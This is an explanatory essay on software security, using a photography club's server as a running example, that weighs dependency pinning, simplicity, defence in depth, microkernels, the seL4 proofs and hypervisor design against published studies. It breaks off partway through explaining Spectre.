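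When the club can't avoid a dependency, it can still limit what the dependency can do. The sandboxed decoder would give a malicious image library very little to steal, but only if the club also installs the library somewhere it can do no harm. In October 2026 somebody published a malicious version of a package from Tensorlake, a company that provides isolated environments for AI agents. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran during installation on developers' own machines, where Tensorlake's isolation didn't apply.

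### Pinned versions and late updates

The club can also *pin* its dependencies, which means installing exact versions until somebody decides to change them. PyPI recommends a lock file that records each package's version number and cryptographic fingerprint, so that nobody can substitute a different file under the same number. In July 2026 PyPI began rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old, to stop attackers from poisoning versions that people consider safe.

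Pinning keeps out good releases as well as bad ones. If the decompression library's author fixes a flaw, the club won't get the fix until it updates its lock file. Zimmermann and colleagues found that for most of the period they studied, 30–40% of npm packages relied on code with a publicly known, unpatched vulnerability. Pinning is one cause, and another is that some authors never publish a fix. Developers surveyed in *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) also complained that security tools produce so many warnings that the serious ones are hard to pick out.

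A compromise is to keep updating but wait a few days before installing a new release. Willison recommends this *dependency cooldown* because people usually spot malicious releases within hours. The main package tools for Python and JavaScript now support it. However, it also delays security fixes.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the two risks compare. Suppose that:

- The club has 79 dependencies, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a malicious release, which makes 0.079 malicious releases per year.
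- Nine out of ten malicious releases last for 2 hours and 32 minutes, like LiteLLM's, and the rest last for 34 days, like the xz backdoor.
- Four times a year, a dependency's author fixes a flaw that a stranger could use to break into the server. Every day without the fix carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in.

The club updates once a night, so it has about an 11% chance of catching a malicious release that lasts for two and a half hours. If it installs every release without waiting, its yearly risk from malicious releases is 0.079 × (0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1), or about 1.5%. Waiting seven days avoids the short-lived releases and lowers that risk to 0.8%. But it also delays four fixes by seven days each, and those 28 days, at 0.1% a day, add 2.8%.

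A software company that fetches the latest versions all day would catch every malicious release, so it has much more to gain from waiting:

| Policy | Club, updating once a night | Company, fetching updates all day |
|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 1.5% | 7.9% |
| Wait seven days for everything | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| Wait seven days, except for security fixes | 0.8% | 0.8% |

With these numbers, a blanket delay more than halves the company's risk but more than doubles the club's. The result depends on how quickly attackers exploit known flaws. If the daily chance of a break-in were below about 0.03%, a blanket delay would help the club too.

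Exempting security fixes is best for both, and PyPI reports that Dependabot and Renovate, two popular update tools, do this by default. But when an author fixes a flaw without announcing it, the tool treats the fix as an ordinary update and holds it back. An attacker who passed off a malicious release as a security fix would also skip the wait.

Malware can be discovered even if everybody waits before installing new releases, because researchers scan packages as they appear. They identified the malicious Tensorlake release about 11 minutes after publication. Some malware is found only after somebody installs it, as happened with LiteLLM, where it crashed the user's machine. Scanning is much less likely to catch something like the xz backdoor, because the attacker had two years to prepare and took care to hide the code. A seven-day wait would have expired almost four weeks before Freund noticed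 his slow logins.

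## Are simpler systems more reliable?

Sandboxes, pinned versions and update delays give the photography club's administrator more to set up and maintain. Many programmers would tell her to remove things instead, because a simple server has less that can go wrong. The best-known version of this advice is "Simplicity is prerequisite for reliability", from a list of unwelcome truths about computing in *How do we tell truths that might hurt?* (Dijkstra, 1975). Dijkstra gave no argument for it there, and he claimed only that a complicated system can't be reliable, so a simple system could still be unreliable.

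Hoare (1980), in *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, argued for simplicity from experience. He concluded that a designer can make a system "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or "so complicated that there are no obvious deficiencies". His employer had abandoned a software project after more than thirty person-years of work, and a senior manager told Hoare he had let his programmers do things that he himself didn't understand. Hoare stopped allowing anything he didn't understand and turned down features that would take more than three months. His teams began to deliver on time, but they had also become smaller and started visiting customers, so the story doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity.

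Hoare's idea of simplicity allowed extra instructions if they made a program easier to reason about. His team's first compiler added a check to every use of an array to make sure that the program stayed inside it, so a wrong index produced an error message instead of unpredictable behaviour. When the company offered customers a way to switch the checks off and gain speed, they all refused. Heartbleed happened because OpenSSL lacked a check of this kind.

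Saltzer (1973) argued in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics* that protection code especially needs to be simple, because routine use doesn't reveal unwanted ways in. He and Schroeder repeated this argument two years later. The 1973 paper also describes two features that were removed from Multics, a time-sharing system at MIT. One warned users who tried to share a file with somebody who didn't exist. It was meant to catch typing errors, but it let anyone find out who had an account. The other let all the files in a directory share a common list of permissions. A single change to that list could affect each file differently, which led to frequent mistakes, so the designers replaced it with a less flexible scheme that people could understand.

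### Faults in large and small modules

Most tests of the claim compare the modules of one program, the separate units that programmers write and manage. If simplicity helps, short modules should have fewer faults than long ones. The answer depends on whether researchers count all the faults in a module or the faults per line, called *fault density*.

*Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1982) examined errors made during the development of a medium-sized satellite program and found more errors per line in shorter modules. One possible explanation is that every module has to exchange data with others, which leads to mistakes, and short modules have about as many of these mistakes as long ones. Another is that testers missed more of the errors in long modules. Several later studies found the same pattern, and some found a U-shaped curve, with the fewest faults per line in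 medium-sized modules. Some researchers concluded that splitting programs into small pieces is harmful.

El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Class Size for Object-Oriented Software*, argue that the high density of small modules is a product of arithmetic. Density is faults divided by size, so a graph of density against size has size on both axes. Suppose that every module has two faults, whatever its length. A 50-line module then has 40 faults per thousand lines and a 500-line module has 4, although length has no effect on the number of faults. More generally, if faults and size are unrelated, the correlation between density and size is roughly

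r ≈ −V₂ / √(V₁² + V₂²)

where V₁ is the standard deviation of the fault counts divided by their mean, and V₂ is the same for the sizes. If the two are equal, the correlation is about −0.71.

El Emam and colleagues studied classes (the modules of an object-oriented program) in two C++ systems and a Java system, using four measures of size. Larger classes were more likely to have faults, but the researchers found no size threshold above which faults suddenly became more common.

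This is a good reason to distrust rules such as "no module over 200 lines", but it doesn't quite settle whether splitting a module is harmful. If every module had two faults whatever its length, splitting one 500-line module into ten would raise the total from two to twenty. Comparing existing modules can't show whether that would happen, because programmers don't choose module lengths at random.

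Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied 140 modules from one release of a telephone switching system and 246 from the next. In the first release, a fifth of the modules contained 60% of the faults found before release but only 30% of the code, so size alone didn't explain why faults clustered. Complexity measures did no better. The usual one, *cyclomatic complexity*, counts the independent paths through a piece of code, which increase with every "if" and loop. According to *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics*, which summarises the study, cyclomatic complexity correlated closely with the number of lines and was not significantly better than line count at identifying faulty modules.

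Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić (2013), in *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems*, repeated the analysis on five releases of another telephone system. Longer modules tended to have more faults, but the correlation was weak, ranging from 0.06 to 0.37. The correlation between module length and faults per line before release was negative, between −0.10 and −0.19.

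The two studies disagree about whether modules with many faults before release also tend to have faults afterwards, which matters more for security. In Fenton and Ohlsson's releases, 93% and 77% of the faults found before release were in modules that had none afterwards, so a high count of early faults seemed to be a sign of thorough testing. In the five later releases, the figures were between 2% and 26%, so modules with many faults in testing tended to have faults after release too. Galinac Grbac and colleagues counted only faults from the first tests at customers' sites as "after release", but they point out that adding later faults could only lower their percentages.

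### Is it complexity or just length?

Some researchers had reported that classes with many connections to other classes, or with other complicated structures, have more faults. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999; journal version 2001) tested this on a large C++ telecommunications program, counting a class as faulty only if one of its faults had caused a failure in use. The usual measures of complexity were associated with faults at first, but none of them was when the researchers compared classes of similar size.

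Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, objects to this method. A confounding variable has to come before the thing it confounds, and developers can measure many features of a design before they know how long the code will be. If a tangled design makes the code longer, and longer code has more faults, then adjusting for length hides part of the harm the tangled design does. The objection is fair, and the data can't settle it. But Tahir and Xiao (2021) note that another group later found the same effect of size for most such measures.

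The dispute matters less to the photography club than to a researcher, because a plainer design with less code should have fewer faults whether complexity causes them directly or by making the code longer. However, the administrator may learn little more from a tool's "complexity score" than from counting lines.

All these studies count faults that somebody found, mostly by testing or using the software normally. By Saltzer's argument, those are the wrong faults to count for protection code. *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011) studies vulnerabilities directly. It compares files that had a known vulnerability with files that didn't, in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel as distributed by Red Hat. Of 28 measures of how complex each file was, how often programmers had changed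 it, and how many people had worked on it, 24 differed between the two groups in both projects.

A model that combined all three kinds of measure identified over 80% of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged less than 25% of the others. Using it would have reduced the number of files to inspect by at least 71% compared with picking files at random. But the number of lines to inspect would have fallen by only about 28% in the worse of the two projects, because the flagged files were much longer than average. Vulnerabilities do gather in complicated code, though much of the effect comes from the amount of code. The history of changes and the number of developers also contributed to the result, so it isn't a measure of complexity alone.

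Counting flaws per line helps a team decide where to spend its time. The total matters more to an attacker, since one flaw may be enough. Suppose the club's gallery software has 50,000 lines with one flaw per thousand, and the administrator can replace it with a 10,000-line program that has two flaws per thousand. The number of flaws would fall from 50 to 20, so she should probably switch, even though the new code is worse per line.

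### Removing unused code

A more direct test is to remove the parts of an existing program that its owner doesn't use and see whether it becomes safer. Engineers call this *debloating*. In *Less is More*, Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis (2019) debloated four popular web applications, including WordPress and the database management tool phpMyAdmin. They performed typical tasks in each application, recorded which code ran, and removed the rest, either by whole files or by individual functions.

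Removing functions made the applications 46% smaller on average and halved their cyclomatic complexity. It also removed the code behind dozens of previously discovered vulnerabilities. An attacker can't exploit a flaw in a function that has been removed, so this is strong evidence that removal helps against some real flaws. Removal doesn't fix flaws in the features that people use, such as the club's upload form. The result also depends on which actions are recorded. If nobody resets a password during the recording, the tool may remove the code for resetting passwords.

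Brown and Pande (2019) reached a less encouraging conclusion about compiled programs in *Is Less Really More?* Attackers who have corrupted such a program's memory often can't add their own code, so they string together short sequences of instructions already in the program, called *gadgets*. Many debloating researchers had counted gadgets before and after removing code and treated a large drop as a gain in security.

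But an attacker needs only a few kinds of gadget. If a program has 10,000 gadgets and a debloating tool removes 7,000, the remaining 3,000 may still include every kind the attacker wants. Brown and Pande found cases like this, and others where debloating introduced useful gadgets because the compiler arranges instructions differently when the source code changes. On these measures, a smaller program could be as easy to attack as the original, or easier.

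The two papers measure different stages of an attack. Azad and colleagues ask whether a known flaw is still in the program, while Brown and Pande ask what an attacker can do after exploiting one. Removing code can therefore eliminate several flaws and leave the remaining ones as dangerous as before.

Later work suggests that the tools themselves are a bigger problem. In *A Broad Comparative Evaluation of Software Debloating Tools*, Brown, Meily and colleagues (2024) ran ten tools on 20 programs. On programs of medium or high complexity, only 22% of attempts produced a version that worked acceptably. Only 13% of all attempts produced a program that was both correct and robust when compared with the original on a wide range of inputs. The tools usually made little difference to security by the paper's measures.

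It is therefore safer to leave a feature out, or to switch it off with a setting the developers have tested, than to let a tool remove it afterwards. The Windows owners who unknowingly ran a web server could have avoided Code Red by turning that server off with an ordinary setting.

### Two layers that each fail 1% of the time

The evidence so far favours less code, but engineers also make systems more reliable by adding parts. Many aircraft have more than one engine, and the club keeps a backup of its pictures. Security engineers apply the same idea through *defence in depth*, using several protective layers so that one failure does not compromise the whole system.

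Suppose the club has two layers of defense around its picture decoder. The sandbox keeps the decoder away from the rest of the server, and file permissions stop it from opening members' folders if it gets out. Each layer fails against 1% of attacks. If the failures are independent, both layers fail against 1% × 1% = 0.01% of attacks, a hundredfold improvement over one layer.

But the operating system's kernel enforces both layers, so a single kernel flaw could defeat them together. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures are shared. These shared failures let through 0.1% of attacks. Each layer also fails separately against 0.9%, and the separate failures coincide in 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.0081% of attacks. In total, about 0.11% of attacks get past both layers, or eleven times the figure for independent layers.

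| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.100% |

The second layer is well worth having despite the shared failures. The third adds almost nothing, because it can't reduce the 0.1% of cases in which every layer fails at once. The administrator would gain more by moving one layer out of the kernel's control, for example by decoding pictures on a separate machine.

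These figures also assume that attacks arrive at random. An attacker who finds the kernel flaw can use it every time, and skilled attackers look for such flaws. Against them, the shared weakness matters far more than the table suggests.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, their versions would fail independently. A system would run all the versions and take a vote, so that a mistake in one wouldn't matter. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

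Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked separately, using the same specification. Each version had to pass 200 test cases before the researchers, Knight and Leveson, accepted it. They then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the answers with those of a carefully tested reference program.

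Six of the programs never failed, and 23 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and as many as eight failed in some. This was far more often than chance would produce, so the researchers rejected with great confidence the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Students at different universities had made the same mistakes, often in awkward parts of the geometry.

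Voting still helped. In a companion paper from the same year, Knight and Leveson calculated that an average version failed about 700 times per million cases, while an average group of three failed about 37 times, or roughly 19 times less often. If versions failed independently, each with probability p, at least two of the three would fail together with a probability of about 3p². For p = 0.0007, that gives one or two failures per million. Shared mistakes thus eliminated most of the benefit that a designer would have expected.

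Supporters of the method objected that the students' development process wasn't rigorous enough, and professionals might well have shared fewer mistakes. But there is a general reason to expect some shared failures even from excellent teams. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) set it out in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a particular input. θ is higher for hard inputs than for easy ones. If p is the average of θ over all inputs, then

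P(both of two versions fail) = p² + Var(θ)

The variance can't be negative, so two versions fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. Suppose that 2% of inputs are hard, and that each version gets half of those wrong and all the others right. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs, but two versions fail together on 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of them, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if failures were independent. This can happen without the teams copying from each other, as long as they find the same inputs difficult.

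The teams writing the versions should therefore find different things difficult. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams use different methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which can be negative. When it is, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. Wheeler's compiler test relies on a similar difference between the two compilers. A second password check that uses the same library as the first offers much less protection.

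### Safeguards that cause accidents

In October 1966 a metal plate came loose inside the Fermi 1 nuclear reactor near Detroit and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted. The designers had added the plate late in the project as a safety measure. The sociologist Charles Perrow tells this story in *Normal Accidents* (1984), where he argues that safeguards can make some systems more dangerous.

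Perrow thinks that serious accidents are inevitable, even if rare, in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators don't expect and can't immediately see. In a tightly coupled system, one event leads quickly to the next, so people have little time to step in. A new safeguard is one more part that can interact with the others, and it can make the system harder for operators to understand.

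Scott Sagan applied this to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). In January 1968, an American B-52 carrying nuclear bombs crashed near Thule air base in Greenland, which had a radar to warn of Soviet missiles. The bomber had been watching the base as a backup, so that commanders could tell a communications failure from an attack. If the crash had destroyed the base's communications or set off a bomb, the backup could have caused the kind of false alarm it was meant to prevent.

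In a paper of 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, Sagan describes three ways in which adding guards can backfire:

- More guards means more people who might be working for a thief, and that risk compounds in the same way as the risk from dependencies.
- Guards may pay less attention when they know that others are on duty.
- Managers may take greater risks because they feel well protected.

Adding a second reviewer can help little, or even do harm, if it makes both reviewers less careful. Suppose that reviewers make mistakes independently, and that one working alone misses 10% of the dangerous changes to a program. Two equally careful reviewers would together miss 1%. If each relies on the other and misses 30%, the pair misses 9%, which is barely better than one reviewer working alone. If each misses more than about 32%, the pair does worse than one reviewer working alone.

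Other researchers are more hopeful. A group at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous and complicated work with few serious accidents, and credited redundancy, training and a habit of reporting mistakes. Airliners have also become much safer over the decades while gaining more automatic systems and backups. Perrow's theory is hard to test against such cases because it gives no way to measure complexity or coupling in advance, and almost any disaster looks complex afterwards. Safeguards can cause accidents, but the examples of this don't show that safeguards do more harm than good on average, because nobody has a similar collection of accidents that safeguards prevented.

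### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike's Falcon, a security product for detecting attackers, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The crash did not involve an attacker. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters also lost systems.

Falcon runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where it can observe other programs and resist attempts to switch it off. CrowdStrike often sends it small files that describe new signs of an attack. According to the company's own analysis, the failure went like this:

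1. A new kind of detection rule had 21 fields, but the code in Falcon supplied only 20 values to compare with them.
2. Nobody noticed, because every earlier rule of this kind accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never looked for the missing value.
3. The update of 19 July contained a rule that did check field 21. A program that CrowdStrike used to validate its updates had a mistake of its own and approved the file.
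4. Falcon tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the list, and crashed. Because it was in the kernel, Windows crashed too.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines kept crashing at startup before they could download the fix, so people had to repair them one by one.

As with Heartbleed, the code relied on a number that didn't match the data. The file wasn't hostile, and it came from a source Falcon could verify, so Chromium's Rule of 2 would have allowed unsafe code with high privilege to read it. Checking where an input comes from doesn't protect against an honest mistake by the sender.

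The outage also fits Perrow's description. A mismatch between two pieces of code went unnoticed for months, and then an automatic update spread the consequences worldwide before anyone could intervene. Spare machines that also ran Falcon were little help, because they failed at the same time for the same reason.

The company later added a check on the length of the list, began sending these files to a small group of machines first, and gave customers more control over when they receive them. Staged release is more valuable than the length check, which fixes only one bug, because it limits the damage from mistakes nobody has thought of. Like the club's seven-day wait, it also delays protection for the last machines to update.

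Falcon stops real attacks, so the outage doesn't show that the affected companies should have gone without such a product. The machines could be fixed by deleting a file and restarting, whereas a stolen customer database can't be recovered that way. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the harm Falcon prevents with the harm the outage caused, such as how many break-ins these 8.5 million machines would have suffered without Falcon.

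### When a layer earns its place

A new layer is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes. In the example with two layers, the second lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 1% to 0.108%, a reduction of 0.892 percentage points. If flaws in the second layer give attackers another way in that works in more than about 0.9% of attacks, the club would be safer without that layer.

A malware scanner could easily fail this test. It has to parse uploaded pictures to examine them, along with dozens of other formats, and many scanners run with high privileges. The club would have removed the decoder from its privileged code and then added a larger one. The scanner could still be worthwhile if it ran in its own sandbox and could only return "accept" or "reject".

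A rule that blocks outgoing connections from the server is a much better candidate. It takes a few lines and doesn't parse pictures. If the club's router enforces it, it also keeps working when an attacker has taken over the server's kernel, so few failures would disable both the rule and the sandbox. If the rule goes wrong, updates will probably stop arriving, which the administrator can notice and fix.

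She can't calculate the shared failures in advance, but she can look for them. She could list what each layer depends on and see which items appear twice, or switch off one layer at a time and try the same attacks against the others. A second layer that stops nothing that gets past the first only adds code.

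## How much does a small trusted computing base help?

The photography club's sandbox and file permissions can fail together because the same kernel enforces both. If the server runs Linux, that kernel has 26 million lines of code, according to *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018), and all of them run in the processor's privileged mode, where code can bypass any protection. At half a bug per thousand lines, the most optimistic estimate the paper cites, Linux would have about 13,000 bugs, while a kernel of 10,000 lines would have about five. Some engineers therefore put as little as possible in the kernel and run the rest of the operating system as separate programs that don't have to trust one another.

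### Separate machines inside one machine

Many early security kernels enforced one set of rules on everything that ran on the machine. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) illustrates the problem with this using a program that queues documents for a printer. In a military system, the program needs the highest clearance to read everybody's documents. But the rules forbid a program with high clearance from changing anything with a lower classification, since it could leak secrets that way, so it can't delete an unclassified document after printing it. Designers got around this by exempting such programs from the rules, and every exempt program became part of the trusted computing base.

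Rushby suggested designing a secure system as if each part had its own computer. His example is a device that encrypts a computer's messages before they enter a network. A "red" part handles the unencrypted messages, a "black" part sends encrypted ones to the network, and the encryption hardware sits between them. Red also has to send black each message's destination, so a second wire bypasses the encryption. Red's software is too large to verify, and it might send unencrypted messages along this wire. Rushby therefore puts a small program called a censor on the wire to pass only data that looks like a legitimate header. Red could still leak a little information through its choice of valid headers, but a fairly simple censor can make this leak very slow. If each part is in its own box and there are no other wires, the censor is the only software that has to be trusted.

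Several computers usually cost more than one, so Rushby proposed a *separation kernel*, which makes one computer behave like several isolated ones with specified wires between them. The kernel has no rules about secrets, because the censor enforces those. A British government laboratory had already built a separation kernel that used only about 5,000 words of memory. It gave each part of the system a fixed area of memory and let each part run until that part gave up the processor. It also banned *direct memory access* (DMA), which lets devices read and write memory without the processor's checks.

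Someone still has to prove that such a kernel contains no hidden channels, and the channels it is supposed to contain complicate the proof. Rushby's solution is to cut the permitted channels first. If two parts communicate through a shared piece of memory, X, the prover gives one part X1 and the other X2 instead. If the two parts are then completely isolated, X was the only channel between them.

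### Microkernels and monolithic kernels

A *microkernel* applies a similar idea to general-purpose computers. It manages memory, switches between programs and passes messages, but does little else. File systems, network software and device drivers run as ordinary programs, called servers, each with only the access it needs. Linux, Windows and macOS have *monolithic* kernels, which contain most of these services.

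On Linux, the club's picture program has to trust the whole kernel. On a microkernel, it would have to trust only the microkernel and the servers it uses, such as the file system. If an attacker took over the driver for a USB device that the program never uses, the pictures would still be safe.

This isolation takes time. A program that reads a file on Linux switches into the kernel and back. With a microkernel, the program and the file server each make that switch, and the processor also switches from the program to the file server and back. Early microkernels were slow, and one of them was the basis of an IBM operating system whose failure cost $2 billion. The L4 microkernel of 1993 showed that they didn't have to be slow. A round trip between two programs on L4 typically takes 500–800 processor cycles, a fraction of a microsecond on modern hardware. Apple said in 2015 that its Secure Enclave,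 a separate processor that guards encryption keys, runs a customised L4 kernel (quoted in lecture notes from ucbrise, a research group at Berkeley).

### The 115 critical flaws in Linux

Biggs and colleagues tested the benefit of this design against all 115 Linux flaws that a public catalogue rated critical as of late 2017. They imagined an operating system with all of Linux's features built on seL4, a microkernel with a mathematical proof of correctness. The imagined system runs a bug-free program that needs the network, stored files and a display. For each flaw, two of the researchers independently judged what an attacker could still do to that program, and the third settled any disagreement. They could not judge three of the flaws because there was too little information.

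| What the attacker could still do to the program | Flaws | Share of 112 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because of the split alone | 33 | 29% |
| Nothing, provided that the microkernel is proven correct | 12 | 11% |
| Stop a service that it needs | 19 | 17% |
| Read or change some of its data | 43 | 38% |
| As much as on Linux | 5 | 4% |

The split and the proof together would remove 45 of the flaws, or 40%. Another 62 would no longer be critical, and the remaining five still would be.

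One of the 33 flaws was in a driver for wireless USB devices. A subtraction could produce a negative number, which the driver treated as an enormous length, so a specially built packet could overwrite the kernel's memory. In the imagined system, the driver would be a separate program with very little access. One of the 12 concerned permissions for pages of memory, which even a microkernel has to manage itself. One of the last five, in a phone's touchscreen driver, let an attacker replace the phone's start-up software and take control before any kernel began to run.

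The study's main weakness is that nobody has built the system it describes. A new operating system would have its own flaws, and the study counts only those that Linux had. It also assumes that the program takes precautions, such as encrypting its files so that a hijacked file server can't read them. Most existing programs don't, since on Linux there is little point. On the other hand, the study may understate the benefit of a small trusted computing base, because it requires a trustworthy display, which many programs don't need.

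The classifications are also judgements. The paper concludes that an attacker could use one file-system flaw only to stop the service, but its results table lists the same flaw among the 43 that threaten data. A reader of Heiser's blog post *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018) asked why two USB flaws had received different scores, and Heiser replied that the details were hard to reconstruct after more than five years. He had spent about a quarter of a century improving microkernels, and the other two researchers were undergraduates working with him. Outsiders who didn't know which result the researchers hoped for would have been better judges.

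Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points. It is probably larger, because the flaws aren't independent. For example, 12 of the 43 have almost consecutive catalogue numbers and the same score. Catalogue ratings are also higher for flaws that attackers can exploit over a network, so the sample may be less informative about an attacker whose code is already running on the machine.

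The 29% figure is the most convincing, because it mainly requires that a service the program doesn't use can't reach the program's data. Engineers already achieve this kind of separation in microkernel-based systems such as QNX, which is common in safety-critical products. The 96% of flaws that would no longer be critical is less reassuring than it sounds, because an attacker could still read or change data with 43 of them, and a flaw that exposed Ana's pictures would matter to her whether or not it was officially critical.

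Heiser called the use of Linux in security-critical systems "professional malpractice". One reader objected that no microkernel system could run all the server software they needed. Heiser conceded that anyone who wants full Linux compatibility has to use Linux. The club also has to use Linux, unless it wants to rebuild much of its server.

### What the seL4 proof covers

The proof shows that seL4's C code does exactly what a written specification describes, for every possible input. If its assumptions hold, this rules out buffer overflows, infinite loops and crashes in the kernel. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, further proofs for some versions show that one program can't read another's data, change it, or take its resources without permission. Another proof shows that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

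Klein (2009) reports that the proof ran to 200,000 lines, for a kernel of 8,700 lines of C. The later account by Klein (2014) gives the costs:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving that the C code is correct | 20.5 |
| Proving the security properties | 4.1 |
| Checking the machine code | 2 |

The first two cost $362 per line of code. About nine of the 20.5 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse, and Klein expected a similar kernel and proof to take about eight person-years in total.

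Student projects and an early version for another processor had exposed 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest, and the proof exposed 144 more. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability.

Changing a verified kernel can also take a lot of work. One new feature affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify, because it broke assumptions that the rest of the proof used. Heiser thinks the effort grows with the square of the code's size. Linux is about 2,600 times as long as a 10,000-line kernel, so by that rule verifying it would take about 80 million person-years, compared with the 12 he gives for seL4.

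seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. The proof assumes that:

- about 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct;
- the hardware works as its formal model predicts;
- devices that use DMA are absent or don't misbehave.

The proof that secrets don't leak also doesn't cover timing, so one program might get information about another from how long an operation takes. No proof can show that the specification describes what people want.

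By the seL4 project's own account, nobody has found a functional error in the verified code since 2009. But people have found small defects in every kind of unverified kernel code, including the start-up code, and in multicore versions. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists a multicore proof and protection against timing channels as work in progress.

In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, a talk for seL4 developers, Andronick warned that inappropriate claims about the proof could have serious consequences in real systems. A company could truthfully advertise a product as running on a verified kernel even if the software running on top of it was full of security holes. If the club moved its server to seL4, its own code could still mishandle a file name containing "../", despite the kernel's proof.

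### Bugs where proven code meets unproven code

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers and has to keep those copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the *shim layer*, the unproven code that connects the proven code to the network and the disk.
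- Three were in the tools that run the proof checks.
- Two were in the specifications or tests.

The researchers found no bugs in the proven protocols, though they looked specifically for them during more than eight months of work. Mature systems of the same kind without proofs had many protocol bugs, so the proofs seem to have prevented them.

The shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. One server assumed that a single network read would return a client's whole request, so it crashed when a request arrived in pieces. In the same system, a client could hide a second command inside the name of the item it asked for, and the server would carry it out. Two of the tool bugs could make the checks approve an incorrect program.

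The parts that contained the bugs were typically only a few hundred lines long, so ordinary testing can concentrate on them. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. But they didn't look for bugs in the operating systems, the core of the proof checkers or the hardware, so the study can't show that those parts are safer. It also covers only three prototypes.

### The software behind a small hypervisor

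Cloud companies usually run several customers' servers as virtual machines on one computer. A *hypervisor* keeps them apart, much as a separation kernel would. Lie (2005), in *Reducing the Trusted Computing Base*, estimated that moving the security-critical part of an application into its own virtual machine, with a minimal operating system, would cut the code it has to trust from millions of lines to tens of thousands.

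Murray, Milos and Hand (2008), in *Improving Xen Security through Disaggregation*, showed how easily such an estimate can leave something out. Xen, a popular hypervisor, had about 100,000 lines. But creating a new virtual machine was the job of a separate management system, which could read and change every customer's memory. Each customer therefore had to trust all of this:

| Part | Lines of code |
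|---|---|
| Hypervisor | 101,000 |
| Management system's Linux kernel | 1,510,000 |
| Drivers for that kernel | up to 2,400,000 |
| Standard C library | 705,000 |
| Python | 360,000 |
| Xen's own management programs | 29,000 |

The total is up to 5.1 million lines, of which the hypervisor makes up about 2%. This total is too low, because any other program the administrator ran on the management system could have the same power. Murray and colleagues describe the trusted computing base as "indefinitely large and dynamic".

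They moved the code that builds virtual machines into a separate, small virtual machine. This added about 10,000 lines to the trusted computing base and removed 1.1 million. Customers also no longer had to trust whatever the administrator chose to run. But about 4 million lines remained, nearly all of them in the management system's kernel and drivers. These had to stay because they controlled devices that could use DMA to write anywhere in memory. If newer hardware confined each device to its own part of memory, the kernel could also be removed from the trusted computing base, and the total would fall to about 111,000 lines plus the code that controls that hardware.

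DMA causes trouble in all three designs. The British separation kernel banned it, the seL4 proof assumes that it does no harm, and Xen's customers had to trust millions of lines of code because of it. A designer who counts only kernel code can easily miss a network card that can overwrite the kernel.

Murray and colleagues also doubt that the number of lines is the best measure. Suppose that trusted code performs one step, an untrusted program calculates something from the result, and trusted code then acts on the answer. The trusted code has to check everything that comes back and handle a program that calls the second step without the first. Moving the calculation into the trusted computing base adds lines but removes those checks and opportunities for error, so it can make the system safer if the calculation is simple.

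### Spectre and Rowhammer

Counting lines of code also leaves out the hardware. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that affects most modern processors. To save time, a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running the instructions on that path. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but the extra work may already have loaded data into the *cache*, a small, fast memory that programs share.

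Suppose a program checks that a position is within a list before reading the list. An attack could go like this:

1. The attacker sends many valid positions, so the processor comes to expect the check to pass.
2. They send a position beyond the end of the list. The processor works ahead, reads a secret byte there, and uses it to choose which of 256 places in memory to load.
3. The check fails and the processor discards the result, but the place it loaded is still in the cache.
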